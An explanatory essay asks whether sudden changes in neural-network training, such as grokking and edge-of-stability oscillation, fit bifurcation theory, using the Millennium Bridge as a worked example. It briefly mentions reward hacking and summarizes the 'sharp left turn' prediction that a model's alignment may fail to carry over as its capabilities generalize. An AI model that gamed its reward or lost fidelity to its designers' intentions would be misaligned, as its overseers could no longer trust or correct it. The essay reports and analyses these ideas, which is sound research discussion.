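# Do sudden shifts in AI behavior fit the theory of bifurcations?

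## What a bifurcation is and what the comparison with AI requires

A bifurcation is a change in the number, type or stability of a system's long-run states as a parameter passes a critical value. Bifurcation theory, part of the mathematics of dynamical systems, explains how a gradual change in a cause can produce a sudden change in its effect. Engineers apply it to aircraft wings that begin to flutter above a certain airspeed and to footbridges that begin to sway under a large enough crowd. Trained AI systems also change suddenly. A network's accuracy on new examples can jump after a long standstill, and a model can start reward hacking, which means earning high reward in a way its designers did not intend. These changes may be bifurcations, or they may only resemble them on a graph.

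### States, modes and eigenvalues

A system's state is the list of numbers that, together with its rule of motion, determines what it does next. For a pendulum, these are its angle and angular speed. A fixed point is a state that the rule leaves unchanged, such as the pendulum hanging at rest, and it is stable if small disturbances die out. A control parameter, such as the wind speed over a wing, is a quantity whose gradual change brings the system to a threshold.

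To test whether a fixed point is stable, one disturbs the system slightly and keeps only the effects proportional to the disturbance. The motion then splits into modes, which are patterns of change that evolve independently. Each mode has a number called its eigenvalue, $\lambda$, and a disturbance in that mode changes in size as $e^{\lambda t}$, so it fades if $\lambda$ is negative and grows if $\lambda$ is positive. Eigenvalues can also come in complex pairs. The disturbance then oscillates, fading if the real part of $\lambda$ is negative and growing if it is positive. In a system that moves in discrete steps, each step multiplies the disturbance by $\lambda$, so the disturbance fades if $|\lambda|$ is below 1 and grows if it is above 1.

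A fixed point loses its stability when the first of its eigenvalues reaches the stability limit, and how it reaches that limit determines what the system does next. In a Hopf bifurcation, a complex pair of eigenvalues crosses the limit and the steady state gives way to an oscillation. In a flip bifurcation, an eigenvalue of a system that evolves in discrete steps passes $-1$, and the system begins to alternate between two states. In a saddle-node bifurcation, a stable and an unstable state meet and vanish, or appear together.

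### Soft and hard onset

Close to a Hopf bifurcation, the amplitude $r$ of the oscillation follows a very short equation, given suitable units:

$$\frac{dr}{dt} = \mu r - r^3$$

Here $\mu$ is the control parameter, defined so that the threshold is at $\mu = 0$. The amplitude $r$ is the order parameter, a measured quantity that distinguishes the state before a transition from the state after it. Setting the right-hand side to zero gives the long-run states. For negative $\mu$, the only one is $r = 0$, which means no oscillation. For positive $\mu$, the state $r = 0$ still exists but is unstable, and there is also a stable oscillation of size $r = \sqrt{\mu}$. This oscillation grows from zero as $\mu$ increases and shrinks along the same curve if $\mu$ is lowered again. This is called soft onset, or supercritical onset in textbooks.

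Now reverse the sign of the cubic term. The oscillation then feeds its own growth, and some further term has to stop it:

$$\frac{dr}{dt} = \mu r + r^3 - r^5$$

The states other than rest satisfy $\mu + r^2 - r^4 = 0$, so

$$r^2 = \frac{1 \pm \sqrt{1 + 4\mu}}{2}$$

Suppose the system is at rest and $\mu$ rises slowly from well below zero. The system stays at rest until $\mu = 0$, where rest becomes unstable. There is no small stable oscillation nearby, so the system jumps to the state with the plus sign, at $r = 1$. If $\mu$ then falls, the oscillation persists as long as the square root is real, down to $\mu = -1/4$, where $r$ is still about 0.71. There the stable oscillation meets the unstable one (the minus sign), both vanish in a saddle-node bifurcation, and the system drops back to rest. This behavior is called hard onset, or subcritical onset. The oscillation starts at $\mu = 0$ but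 stops at $\mu = -1/4$, and this difference is called hysteresis.

When $\mu$ is between $-1/4$ and 0, rest and oscillation are both stable, and the unstable state between them sets how large a disturbance the resting system can withstand. A disturbance has to reach about 0.34 to set off the full oscillation at $\mu = -0.1$, but only 0.1 at $\mu = -0.01$. So a noisy system with a hard onset may well jump before it reaches the computed threshold, and reversing the last small increase in the cause will not return it to rest.

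For small $r$, both equations reduce to $dr/dt = \mu r$. Below the threshold, a small disturbance fades over a time of roughly $1/|\mu|$, which is ten times longer at $\mu = -0.01$ than at $\mu = -0.1$. This slower recovery near some kinds of threshold is called critical slowing down, and it can serve as a warning sign. It doesn't indicate whether the onset will be soft or hard, because that depends on the cubic term, which is negligible for very small disturbances.

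### Why a few variables can be enough

Near a threshold, an equation in one variable can accurately describe a bridge that can move in countless ways or a neural network that may have billions of adjustable numbers. Most modes then have eigenvalues well inside the stability limit, so disturbances in them die out quickly, while disturbances in the mode about to lose its stability hardly decay at all. After a short while, the fast modes simply follow the slow one, whose stability determines that of the whole system.

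*A Bifurcation Theory Framework for Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (Gan, 2026) gives the formal version, known as the reduction principle. The principle simplifies the problem greatly only if few modes are at the stability limit at once. This restriction matters for neural networks because most modern ones have far more adjustable numbers than training examples. Those numbers can therefore change in many directions without affecting the training error. Each of these directions is exactly at the limit, and Gan has to treat them separately from the one that goes unstable.

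### The Millennium Bridge

We can follow the scheme from the physics to a number with London's Millennium Bridge, a footbridge over the Thames. When it opened on 10 June 2000, with up to 2,000 people on it at a time, it swayed sideways far more than its engineers at Arup had expected. Two of them, Tony Fitzpatrick and Roger Ridsdill Smith, describe the day in Ingenia's *Stabilising the London Millennium Bridge*. The bridge swayed when large groups were crossing, and the motion died down when the crowd thinned or stopped walking. The bridge closed two days after it opened.

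The energy came from the walkers. Arup's tests showed that a person walking on a moving deck pushes sideways in the direction of the deck's motion, with an average force proportional to its sideways velocity, $F = kV$. Ordinary damping is a force of the same form with the opposite sign, so each walker cancels a little of the bridge's damping. Once enough people are on the deck, no damping is left to stop a small sway from growing. The result is a self-excited oscillation, one whose own motion draws energy from a steady source.

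A critical crowd size follows from setting supply equal to loss. Take a sideways mode of the bridge with mass $M$, frequency $f$ and damping $c$, where $c$ is a fraction of the damping that would stop the deck from swinging at all. This mode resists motion with a drag coefficient of $4\pi c f M$. Against it, $N$ walkers supply $Nk/2$. The one half is there because people near the ends of a span, where the deck hardly moves, contribute little. The two balance at

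$$N_L = \frac{8\pi c f M}{k}$$

*Footbridge Design for Synchronous Lateral Excitation*, by Low and Burnton, gives this as the designers' formula for a mode shaped like a sine curve. The number of walkers is the control parameter and the size of the sway is the order parameter. When the number of walkers passes $N_L$, the net damping turns negative and a complex pair of eigenvalues crosses the stability limit, which is a Hopf bifurcation.

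In December 2000 the engineers tested the north span, which has room for perhaps 700 people, by adding walkers a group at a time. Newland, who advised the bridge's trust independently of Arup, reports in *Vibration of the London Millennium Footbridge* that the sway increased only slightly until 166 people were walking. Then it grew so violently that the engineers had to stop the test.

Why walkers push the way they do is a separate, disputed question. Strogatz, Abrams and colleagues (2005), in *Crowd synchrony on the Millennium Bridge*, explained it by synchrony. In their model, the swaying deck draws people into step with it, people in step push the deck harder, and sway and synchrony begin together at the critical crowd size. The model's onset is soft. This is consistent with the violent swaying in the test, because "soft" describes the settled sway at each crowd size, and the engineers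 stopped the test while the sway was still growing.

Low and Burnton add an observation that fits a hard onset better. With more than $N_L$ people on the deck, the sway sometimes did not start until something, possibly the wind, set it off. Measuring the crowd size at which the sway stopped as the crowd shrank would have been decisive. *Low Dimensional Description of Pedestrian-Induced Oscillation of the Millennium Bridge* (2008) recounts that the engineers cleared the bridge quickly once it was moving strongly, so the test could not provide this measurement.

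Critical slowing down also affected the bridge test. Strogatz and colleagues point out that the bridge responds most slowly at the critical crowd size, so if walkers are added step by step, the crowd grows before the bridge has fully responded, and the observed threshold is too high. Anyone who measures a threshold while the control parameter is still changing risks the same error.

Belykh, Bocian and colleagues (2021) challenged the synchrony account in *Emergence of the London Millennium Bridge instability without synchronisation*. (Allan McRobie is an author of both papers.) They argue that falling into step is a consequence of the sway, not its cause. When two people walk as mirror images of each other on a still deck, their sideways pushes cancel. If the deck shifts left under them, one walker's leg leans more and the other's less, even if neither changes pace. Their pushes then no longer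 cancel, and the net push is, on average, in the direction of the shift.

Their evidence comes partly from other bridges and partly from simulations. On the Clifton Suspension Bridge in Bristol, a crowd set off two sideways modes at once, neither of which matched the average walking pace. In one of the three simulated models, the walkers could not adjust their timing, yet the bridge still became unstable when its net damping turned negative. In the model with the strongest tendency toward synchrony, the sway began before the synchrony. The north-span test cannot settle this, because the engineers had told the walkers to keep a pace that matched the bridge. Physics Today's *London bridges wobble and sway* calls the wobble an unresolved problem.

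The dispute doesn't change the form of the threshold. Belykh and colleagues also find that the critical number of walkers is the bridge's damping divided by the average amount each walker cancels. So a threshold formula can be sound while people still disagree about the mechanism behind it, and a good fit to the critical number is weak evidence for any one mechanism.

The predicted number of walkers is less certain than the form of the formula. Low and Burnton propose $k = 300$ newton-seconds per metre. With the damping that Strogatz and colleagues use for the north span, the formula then gives about 73 walkers. With the damping that Belykh and colleagues use in their simulations of a bridge of the same mass, it gives about 195. The observed number, 166, falls between the two. The predictions differ only because of the damping, which Low and Burnton warn that designers seldom know with confidence.

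No one predicted the threshold before opening day, either. Published work described the effect but included no measurements of the force, and practising engineers did not know that the Auckland Harbour Bridge had swayed under a crowd of demonstrators in 1975. Arup later had crowds walk on the closed bridge and calculated $k$ from its motion. Strogatz and colleagues likewise fitted their one unknown coefficient, the walkers' sensitivity to sway, to the critical number of people observed in the test.

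The theory did better on the repair. Arup used it to choose how much damping to add. In January 2002 a crowd of 2,000 crossed the bridge three times, and accelerations were typically below a sixth of the agreed limits, according to Newland. This was a real forecast, but the test showed only that the new threshold was above the size of the test crowd.

### Training as a system that moves in steps

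A neural network turns an input into an output by means of a large set of adjustable numbers, its weights. Training begins with a loss, a single number that measures how badly the network's outputs miss their targets. The gradient of the loss is the direction in which the weights would have to move to raise it fastest, and a gradient step moves them a little way in the opposite direction:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \nabla L(\theta_t)$$

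Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $L$ for the loss, and $\eta$ for the learning rate, which sets the step size. The state is the full list of weights and the rule of motion is the gradient step, so training is a dynamical system in discrete steps. Its stability depends on the learning rate.

Language models usually go through several kinds of training. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing. Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller set of examples chosen for a particular purpose. In reinforcement learning, the model produces outputs, a scoring procedure assigns each one a reward, and training adjusts the weights to make highly rewarded outputs more likely.

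The comparison with mechanics is imperfect. According to Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, the main difference is that the parameters in a model of a pendulum or a building are set from outside, whereas a network changes its own parameters as it learns. Training data also arrive at random, which adds noise, and engineers often vary the learning rate during a run, so the rule of motion changes too.

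The number of training steps is the system's time, and time is not a control parameter, so a sudden change during training need not be a bifurcation. A ball that creeps across a plateau and then rolls off the edge changes speed abruptly, but its landscape stays the same and no long-run state appears or vanishes. A jump in a training curve may be the same kind of change, or it may be a real bifurcation if some slowly drifting quantity inside the run acts as the control parameter and passes a critical value. Farid sensibly calls a sudden spike in the loss a bifurcation only if a parameter can be shown to cross a stability threshold.

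### Computable thresholds or abrupt turns

Farid, who works at the company Leo AI, also clearly advocates the hopeful view. He writes that the tools developed for pendulums, ships and lasers "transfer directly" to language models and can describe, explain and predict many of their phenomena. If he is right, sudden changes often have a known kind of mechanism, and anyone who identifies it can calculate the threshold much as Low and Burnton do for a footbridge. His own results are more modest. He used the theory to design three controllers to stop a model from repeating itself in a loop. They stopped the loops, but none produced more coherent text than the best fixed setting, and he writes that solving practical problems still lies ahead.

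Nate Soares (2022), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives a well-known statement of the opposite expectation in *A central AI alignment problem*. He predicts a "sharp left turn", in which AI systems at some point start to work very well in domains far outside their training, but their alignment, meaning their fidelity to what their designers intended, fails to carry over with the new abilities. He says he is summarizing this view there, not arguing for it. In a follow-up post, Soares describes a system that "slides into" a well of general capability, and he expects the turn to break many of the system's earlier alignment properties.

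A well is easy to fall into and hard to climb out of, so the image suggests a hard onset with hysteresis. But it does not identify a control parameter or the value at which the slide begins. Others dispute the prediction, arguing that alignment generalizes farther than capabilities do. *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, a later review, sets out their case and traces part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how much autonomy and supervision AI systems will have. Its author is still mostly pessimistic.

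These two expectations can both be true. The equation $dr/dt = \mu r + r^3 - r^5$ has a threshold that anyone can compute, but its onset is still abrupt and hard to reverse. In practice, the expectations differ on whether people can measure the relevant coefficients before the system crosses the threshold or can learn them only from the crossing. In June 2000, engineers understood the mechanics of the Millennium Bridge but did not know the value of $k$.

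### Five questions for every case

A change can be sudden without being a bifurcation. The same five questions help determine whether a sudden change in a footbridge or a training run is one.

1. Is there a smooth control parameter? It has to be something one can change gradually and hold in place, with the behavior changing in kind at a particular value. For the bridge it is the number of walkers.

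2. Does something sustain the new state? The sway lasts only while people keep walking. In AI the usual candidate is optimization pressure, the push that a training objective exerts on a model's behavior, and it needs its own definition in each case.

3. Do a few modes dominate? On the north span one sideways mode was enough. If hundreds of directions matter at once, a short amplitude equation has little to offer.

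4. Does reversing the cause reverse the effect, and at the same value? The sway died down when the crowd thinned, but nobody recorded at what number. For trained systems there is also path dependence, the dependence of the final state on the training history. It is broader than hysteresis, since two runs can end in different places without any parameter having gone up and come back.

5. Did anyone predict the threshold in advance, from measurements made before the system crossed it? For the bridge that opened in 2000 the answer is no. For the repaired bridge, Arup predicted correctly that 2,000 people would not reach it.

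## Deep linear networks: a threshold that can be computed exactly

Engineers had a sound formula for the Millennium Bridge but poor values to put into it. This problem doesn't arise with deep linear networks, because we can calculate from the training data the point at which they will lose something they have learned. However, these networks are too simple to be of much practical use.

Each layer of a deep linear network multiplies its input by a matrix of weights. Ordinary networks also apply a nonlinear function between layers, which lets them compute nonlinear relations. Without that function, the network is equivalent to a single matrix, the product of its layers' matrices, so extra layers don't let it compute anything new. Extra layers still change how the network learns, because training adjusts the separate matrices rather than their product directly.

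The control parameter is the strength of weight decay, $\beta$. Weight decay, a common technique, adds a penalty of $\beta/2$ times the sum of the squared weights to the loss, which shrinks every weight a little at each step. One can raise $\beta$ slowly and hold it at any value, so it meets the first requirement for a bifurcation.

### One equation per feature

Suppose the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance. The learning task then splits into separate features. Each feature is an input pattern that predicts an output pattern, and its strength $s$ is the covariance between the two. Let $x$ be how strongly the network has learned the feature. Without weight decay, training would end at $x = s$.

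In a network with $L$ layers, $x$ is a product of $L$ weights, one per layer. The penalty is smallest if these weights are equal, and weight decay makes them so: Ladewig, Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), in *Cascading Through the Hierarchy*, show that any imbalance between layers dies out exponentially. Each weight is then $w = x^{1/L}$, their squares add up to $Lx^{2/L}$, and the loss from this feature is

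$$\ell(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}(x - s)^2 + \tfrac{\beta L}{2}\, x^{2/L}$$

A learned state is a positive $x$ at which the slope of this loss is zero:

$$x - s + \beta x^{2/L - 1} = 0$$

It helps to write out the motion of a single weight as well. If the steps are small, gradient descent gives

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -\beta w + s w^{L-1} - w^{2L-1}$$

The first term is weight decay. The second is the pull of the training data, which is the optimization pressure here. The third stops the growth once the feature is fully learned.

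### Two layers: soft onset

With two layers, the equation of motion becomes $dw/dt = (s - \beta)w - w^3$. This is the equation for soft onset, $dr/dt = \mu r - r^3$, with $\mu = s - \beta$. Here $w$ is a weight and nothing oscillates, so textbooks call this version a pitchfork bifurcation.

For a feature of strength 0.8, the threshold is therefore $\beta = 0.8$. Above it, the network learns nothing. Below it, $x = 0.8 - \beta$, so the feature grows from zero as $\beta$ falls and shrinks along the same line if $\beta$ rises again. The network also shows critical slowing down. Ladewig and colleagues calculate that a small leftover weight fades only as $1/\sqrt{t}$ at the threshold, rather than exponentially as it would elsewhere.

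### Three layers: hard onset

One more layer changes the type of transition. The equation of motion is now

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -\beta w + s w^2 - w^5$$

Halving a small weight halves the decay but quarters the pull of the data. When the weights are small enough, decay is therefore stronger than the pull of the data, so the unlearned state, $w = 0$, is locally stable for every positive $\beta$.

To find the learned states, solve the slope condition for $\beta$:

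$$\beta = (s - x)\,x^{1/3}$$

The right-hand side is zero at $x = 0$ and at $x = s$, with a peak in between. For any $\beta$ below the peak there are two solutions. The larger is the stable learned state, and the smaller is an unstable state that separates it from the unlearned one. They meet at the peak, which is a saddle-node bifurcation. Setting the derivative to zero gives $3x = s - x$, so $x = s/4$ and

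$$\beta_c = \frac{3s}{4}\left(\frac{s}{4}\right)^{1/3}$$

For $s = 0.8$, the learned state vanishes at $\beta_c \approx 0.351$. At that point $x$ is still 0.2, and it then drops to zero. For any depth of three or more, the same calculation gives

$$x_c = \frac{L-2}{2L-2}\,s, \qquad \beta_c = (s - x_c)\,x_c^{1-2/L}$$

The learned and unlearned states have equal loss at a second special value of $\beta$. Setting $\ell(x) = \ell(0)$ gives $x = s/2$, or $x = 0.4$ at $\beta \approx 0.295$. A physicist would place the phase transition here, because the state of lowest loss changes. But gradient descent follows the local slope, so a network does not switch states when $\beta$ passes this value.

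The table shows the three-layer case for $s = 0.8$. The "tipping weight" is the size every layer's weight must exceed for the feature to grow, and the "barrier" is how much the loss rises from the unlearned state to that point.

| $\beta$ | Learned state | Tipping weight | Barrier | State with lower loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.36 | none | none | none | unlearned |
| 0.32 | $x = 0.34$ | 0.45 | 0.028 | unlearned |
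| 0.295 | $x = 0.40$ | 0.40 | 0.022 | equal |
| 0.10 | $x = 0.69$ | 0.13 | 0.0008 | learned |

If $\beta$ rises to 0.36, the network loses the feature, and lowering $\beta$ again to 0.351, 0.295 or even 0.10 does not bring it back. The textbook equation for hard onset had one threshold when the parameter was rising and another when it was falling, but this network has no return threshold above $\beta = 0$. Lowering $\beta$ only shrinks the disturbance needed to restart learning, to roughly $\beta/s$ in each layer when $\beta$ is small, and the disturbance itself has to come from something else.

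Critical slowing down gives a warning only as $\beta$ rises toward 0.351. When $\beta$ falls again, disturbances to the unlearned state fade at the rate $\beta$, which does not change in any distinctive way at 0.351 or 0.295.

### What depth changes

Ziyin and Ueda (2022) proved in *Exact Phase Transitions in Deep Learning* that the number of hidden layers determines the type of transition. With no hidden layers, the model is ordinary linear regression, and its behavior changes smoothly with weight decay. A network with one hidden layer (two weight matrices) has a continuous transition, and a network with two or more has an abrupt one. They explain this by the power counting above. The penalty is always quadratic in the weights, while each added layer raises the power of the term that rewards fitting the data. When they used a penalty with a matching higher power, the regime in which the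 network learns nothing disappeared.

(Weight decay can also work the other way. In *Weight decay induced phase transitions in multilayer neural networks*, an older physics paper, the jump comes from adding training data, and strong enough weight decay removes it.)

In deeper networks, the outcome depends on the starting weights, which is a form of path dependence. Ziyin and Ueda trained networks with two hidden layers, starting some from small random weights and others from larger ones. Over a wide range of $\beta$, one of the two groups got stuck in a suboptimal state.

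Earlier work proved that deeper networks have a threshold but gave no formula for it. Ladewig and colleagues supply one, and their thresholds for three layers agree with the values above. They also treat many features at once. Each feature has its own equation and threshold, and stronger features survive more weight decay, so as $\beta$ rises, the network loses its features one by one, starting with the weakest. As the number of layers grows, the value of $\beta$ at which the learned state vanishes falls toward $s^2/4$, while the value at which the learned and unlearned states have equal loss falls toward zero. Deeper networks therefore have a wider range of $\beta$ in which a learned feature survives even though the unlearned state has the lower loss.

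The exact solution depends on the separation into independent features, which requires that the patterns that organize the inputs also organize the relation between inputs and outputs. Otherwise, the learned patterns rotate as $\beta$ changes, and Ladewig and colleagues know of no exact solution, though their simulations show the same kind of jumps. A finite training set also shifts the thresholds slightly, and differently for each sample.

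### Does the formula predict the jump?

Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), in *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, provide a direct test. They trained a three-layer linear network on artificial data with two features, of strengths 0.9 and 0.8, changing $\beta$ in steps of 0.01 and retraining to convergence each time. The formula puts the thresholds at 0.411 and 0.351, and the jumps came at 0.42 and 0.36. In both cases this is the first step above the computed value, so the agreement is as close as the sweep could show. (One appendix describes the sweep as upward and another as downward. Only an upward sweep should give these numbers.)

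So the threshold can be predicted. This was easier because the experimenters had made the data themselves and knew both strengths exactly.

### Waiting for noise

The same study describes how a network can leave the unlearned state. Practical training uses stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates each gradient from a small random batch of examples. The noise in these estimates can occasionally push the weights past the tipping point.

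Chemists have a law for waiting times of this kind, named after Arrhenius, and Kramers later derived it for a particle that random kicks drive out of a well. The average waiting time is

$$\tau = \tau_0\, e^{\Delta E / T}$$

where $\Delta E$ is the height of the barrier, $T$ is the temperature, meaning the strength of the noise, and $\tau_0$ sets the time scale. For SGD, the usual approximation is that $T$ is proportional to the learning rate $\eta$ divided by the batch size $B$. The logarithm of the escape time should then be a straight line when plotted against $B/\eta$.

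To trap a network, Ersoy and Wiesner first trained it at a $\beta$ just high enough to destroy the weaker feature, then lowered $\beta$ to 0.32 and kept training. The network stayed without that feature for about 5,500 epochs (passes through the training data), then learned it abruptly. When they destroyed both features first, recovery took more than 10,000 epochs. A network that started from ordinary random weights needed about 10 epochs. Ersoy and Wiesner propose that this mechanism explains grokking, a late jump in accuracy on new examples, but there are several rival explanations.

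These escapes happen at a fixed $\beta$. No state appears or vanishes when the network jumps, so the jump is not itself a bifurcation. The bifurcation creates the two coexisting states, and the network jumps from one to the other at a random time.

They tested the Arrhenius law by measuring escape times at five learning rates, with 50 runs at each. The logarithm of the escape time was nearly linear in $B/\eta$ ($R^2 = 0.991$), and the slope gives a barrier of $0.15 \pm 0.05$.

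At $\beta = 0.32$, the one-variable equation gives a barrier of 0.028, as in the table, which is about five times too low. Ersoy and Wiesner print 0.003, which would be fifty times too low, but this seems to be a slip, since their own formula gives the higher value. (Their first equation also omits the factor $L$ from the penalty, although the later ones include it.) A factor of five is still a large error, because the waiting time grows exponentially with the barrier. If the lower barrier multiplies the waiting time by 10, one five times higher multiplies it by 100,000.

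They attribute the gap to the network's other directions of movement, which they count as 170, although the layer widths they state give 140 weights. This explanation doesn't work as written. The correction they derive is proportional to the temperature, so dividing by the temperature leaves a constant, which moves the whole line up or down without changing its slope. A more ordinary possibility is an error in the conversion from $\eta/B$ to temperature. The conversion requires a constant, which they estimated from the total gradient noise, and any error in that constant rescales the fitted barrier by the same factor while leaving the line straight.

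At $\beta = 0.32$, the learned state of the weaker feature has a higher loss than the unlearned state, by about 0.020. The barrier on the way back is then only about 0.009, so noise that can carry the network over the first barrier should carry it back much sooner. Yet Ersoy and Wiesner describe the state with both features as the one with the lowest loss. That description would be correct at $\beta = 0.03$, the value in the caption to these runs, but the barrier would then be around 0.00002. Neither value makes the reduced model match the fitted barrier.

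Even here, the equation that predicts the bifurcation point to within the experiment's resolution fails to predict how long the network will stay trapped. This seems to me the main lesson for anyone who hopes to compute thresholds for AI systems.

 

### Noise that traps

The Arrhenius law assumes that the noise is equally strong everywhere, but in SGD its strength varies. Mori, Ziyin and colleagues (2021) found in *Power-law escape rate of SGD* that the noise strength near a minimum is proportional to the loss. The barrier to escape is then a difference in the logarithm of the loss. Ersoy and Wiesner acknowledge this result but argue that the plot against $B/\eta$ is still straight. If they are right, a straight line is weak evidence that the slope measures the ordinary barrier, which is a difference in the loss itself.

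Wang and Jacot (2023), in *Implicit bias of SGD in L2-regularized linear DNNs*, study linear networks of three or more layers that fill in the missing entries of a matrix. They prove that, for small enough weight decay and learning rate, SGD can always jump to a state with fewer features, although the wait may be very long, and that the probability of jumping back is zero. They conclude that the constant-temperature picture is inadequate.

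This happens because, in the equation of motion, the data act on each weight through the product of the others. When all the weights for a feature are close to zero, the noise in that direction almost vanishes too. *Stochastic Collapse* (Chen, Kunin and colleagues, 2023) shows that this kind of noise can even pull a network toward the simpler state. If random changes to a weight are proportional to its current size, a 50% gain followed by a 50% loss leaves it at 75% of its starting value. Its typical size therefore shrinks even though the changes average to zero in percentage terms, and it shrinks faster when the noise is stronger.

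The two accounts have opposite implications for how to free a trapped network. On the Arrhenius account, a higher learning rate or a smaller batch should free it sooner, while on the account of Chen and colleagues the same change can make escape harder. The escapes that Ersoy and Wiesner observed favor the Arrhenius account, unless their settings were too large for the theorem of Wang and Jacot to apply. The theorem requires "small enough" settings but doesn't specify how small, so the conflict remains unresolved.

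### Networks that are not linear

The abrupt transitions also occur outside linear networks. Ziyin and Ueda repeated their experiments with tanh, a smooth S-shaped function, between the layers, and found a continuous transition with one hidden layer and an abrupt one with two. Such functions are almost linear near zero, so the argument about small weights still applies. Ziyin and Ueda warn that the argument may not hold for ReLU, a widely used function with a kink at zero.

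*Phase transitions reveal hierarchical structure in deep neural networks* (Ersoy, Cardozo Licha and Wiesner, 2025) used a more realistic task, recognizing handwritten digits. The network had two hidden layers of 128 units each. As $\beta$ rose from zero, the network's error jumped at five main points, and each time it lost the ability to recognize particular digits. Three networks with different starting weights gave nearly identical curves, and a learning rate ten times higher did not move the jumps.

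These are sudden losses of identifiable abilities at reproducible values of a control parameter, which is good evidence for a bifurcation. But Ersoy and colleagues never lowered $\beta$ after raising it, so they did not test for hysteresis. They also leave open whether the pattern holds for transformers, the networks behind today's language models.

No one calculated the five values beforehand, either. Ladewig and colleagues later examined the same digit networks and found that the linear description roughly holds when weight decay is strong. It fails below a $\beta$ of about 0.02, where the layers no longer change in step and the strengths of the learned patterns show no sudden onsets.

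## Gradient descent at too large a step size

The equations for deep linear networks treated training as smooth motion, which is accurate only if the steps are small. In practice they often aren't. Bifurcation theory has a separate version for systems that move in steps, and it includes an instability that smooth motion in a single variable cannot have, because a step can overshoot.

Take the simplest possible loss, a parabola in one weight, $L(u) = \tfrac{1}{2}\lambda u^2$, where $\lambda$ now stands for the curvature. The slope at $u$ is $\lambda u$, so a gradient step gives

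$$u_{t+1} = u_t - \eta\lambda u_t = (1 - \eta\lambda)\,u_t$$

Each step multiplies the distance from the minimum by $1 - \eta\lambda$, which is the eigenvalue of the training step. Suppose the curvature is 10. With a learning rate of 0.05 the factor is 0.5, and the weight slides smoothly toward the minimum. With 0.19 it is $-0.9$, so the weight lands on the opposite side each time, but a little closer. With 0.21 it is $-1.1$, and each landing is farther away than the last. The limit is a factor of $-1$, or

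$$\eta\lambda = 2$$

A network's loss has a curvature in every direction, and the largest of these, called the sharpness, reaches the stability limit first. For a learning rate $\eta$, that limit is a sharpness of $2/\eta$. Farid points out that engineers know the same limit from simulating stiff springs, where too long a time step makes the simulated oscillations grow without bound.

On a parabola, gradient descent diverges at any step size above the limit, because each step multiplies the distance from the minimum by the same factor, whatever that distance is. A new long-run state can appear only if the curvature changes with distance from the minimum.

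### From one resting point to two

The loss $L(u) = (u^2 - 1)^2/4$ has minima at $u = 1$ and $u = -1$, both with curvature 2, so they should become unstable at a learning rate of 1. Hofmann (2026), in *The Map Behind the Flow*, solves this case exactly. Just above $\eta = 1$, a weight that used to settle at $u = 1$ alternates between two points:

$$u_\pm = \frac{1}{2}\left(\sqrt{1 + \frac{3}{\eta}} \pm \sqrt{1 - \frac{1}{\eta}}\right)$$

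The gap between the two alternating values is $\sqrt{1 - 1/\eta}$, which is zero at the threshold, 0.10 at $\eta = 1.01$ and 0.20 at $\eta = 1.04$. This is a flip bifurcation with soft onset, and the gap grows as a square root, just as the amplitude does near a soft Hopf bifurcation. There is no hysteresis. Below $\eta = 1$, the minima attract nearly every starting point in a wide range around them, so the alternation stops at the same learning rate where it began.

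Higher learning rates bring further changes:

| Learning rate | Long-run behavior |
|---|---|
| below 1 | rests at a minimum |
| 1 to 1.236 | alternates between two points |
| 1.236 to 1.302 | cycles through 4 points, then 8, then 16, and so on |
| 1.302 to 2 | mostly chaotic; above 1.598 the weight can cross between the two wells |
| above 2 | almost every run diverges |

At $\eta = 1.1$ the weight alternates between 0.81, where the curvature is 0.99, and 1.12, where it is 2.74. The limit $2/\eta$ is 1.82, so the curvature is below the limit at the first point and above it at the second. An occasional rise in the loss does not prove that training has passed the limit, though. Hofmann shows that from $\eta \approx 0.83$ the loss can rise on some steps while the weight still converges.

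Some losses give a hard onset. For example, $L(u) = u^2/2 + u^4/4$ has curvature 1 at its minimum, so the limit is $\eta = 2$. But the curvature increases away from the minimum, and at $\eta = 1.9$ a weight displaced by more than 0.23 already diverges, because each step overshoots the minimum and lands farther away on the other side. The weight has no distant stable state to settle into.

### How training reaches the limit unaided

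Song and Yun (2023), in *Trajectory Alignment*, credit Jeremy Cohen and colleagues with the surprising discovery, in 2021, that networks reach the threshold of instability during training even when engineers don't raise the learning rate. With a fixed learning rate and the whole training set in every step, the sharpness gradually rises to about $2/\eta$ and then stays close to that value. The loss goes up and down from step to step but falls in the long run. Researchers call the rise progressive sharpening and the regime that follows the edge of stability.

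The control parameter is therefore the product $\eta\lambda$. The designer sets $\eta$, but training raises $\lambda$, so in this case a quantity that drifts during a run does bring the system to a threshold.

At the limit, the oscillation lowers the sharpness $\lambda$, which keeps training from blowing up. Itin (2026) gives a short explanation in *Physics-Inspired Optimizers beyond the Edge of Stability*. If the weights swing by $\delta$ to either side of a point along the sharpest direction, the average loss over the swing exceeds the loss at the middle by about $\tfrac{1}{2}\delta^2\lambda$. Gradient descent reduces this excess by moving the weights toward regions where $\lambda$ is smaller.

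Damian, Nichani and Lee turned the feedback into a pair of equations, which Farid restates. Write $q$ for the displacement along the sharpest direction, $\alpha$ for the rate at which training raises the sharpness, and $g$ for how steeply the sharpness varies with the weights. One training step then changes the two quantities as follows:

$$q \to (1 - \eta\lambda)\,q \quad\text{and}\quad \lambda \to \lambda + \eta\,(\alpha - g^2 q^2)$$

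When the sharpness $\lambda$ exceeds $2/\eta$, the swing $q$ grows. Once $q^2$ exceeds $\alpha/g^2$, the bracket turns negative and the sharpness falls. When the sharpness drops below $2/\eta$, the swing shrinks, the bracket turns positive again, and the sharpness resumes its rise. This cycle, called self-stabilization, keeps the sharpness near $2/\eta$.

The rising sharpness is only partly like the walkers on the bridge. The overshoot drives the oscillation directly, since past the limit each step lands farther up the opposite wall. In the double well, the curvature at the minimum never changes, yet the oscillation lasts for as long as $\eta$ stays above 1. In a network, however, the oscillation lowers the sharpness that caused it. With $\alpha = 0$ in the equations above, the sharpness would sink below $2/\eta$ and the oscillation would die out. Optimization pressure, represented by $\alpha$,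 holds the system at the threshold, so it is more like a crowd that keeps growing than like the push of each walker. Itin describes sharpening as a "slow drive", by analogy with physical systems that repeatedly build up to a critical point and relax.

### Why the sharpness rises

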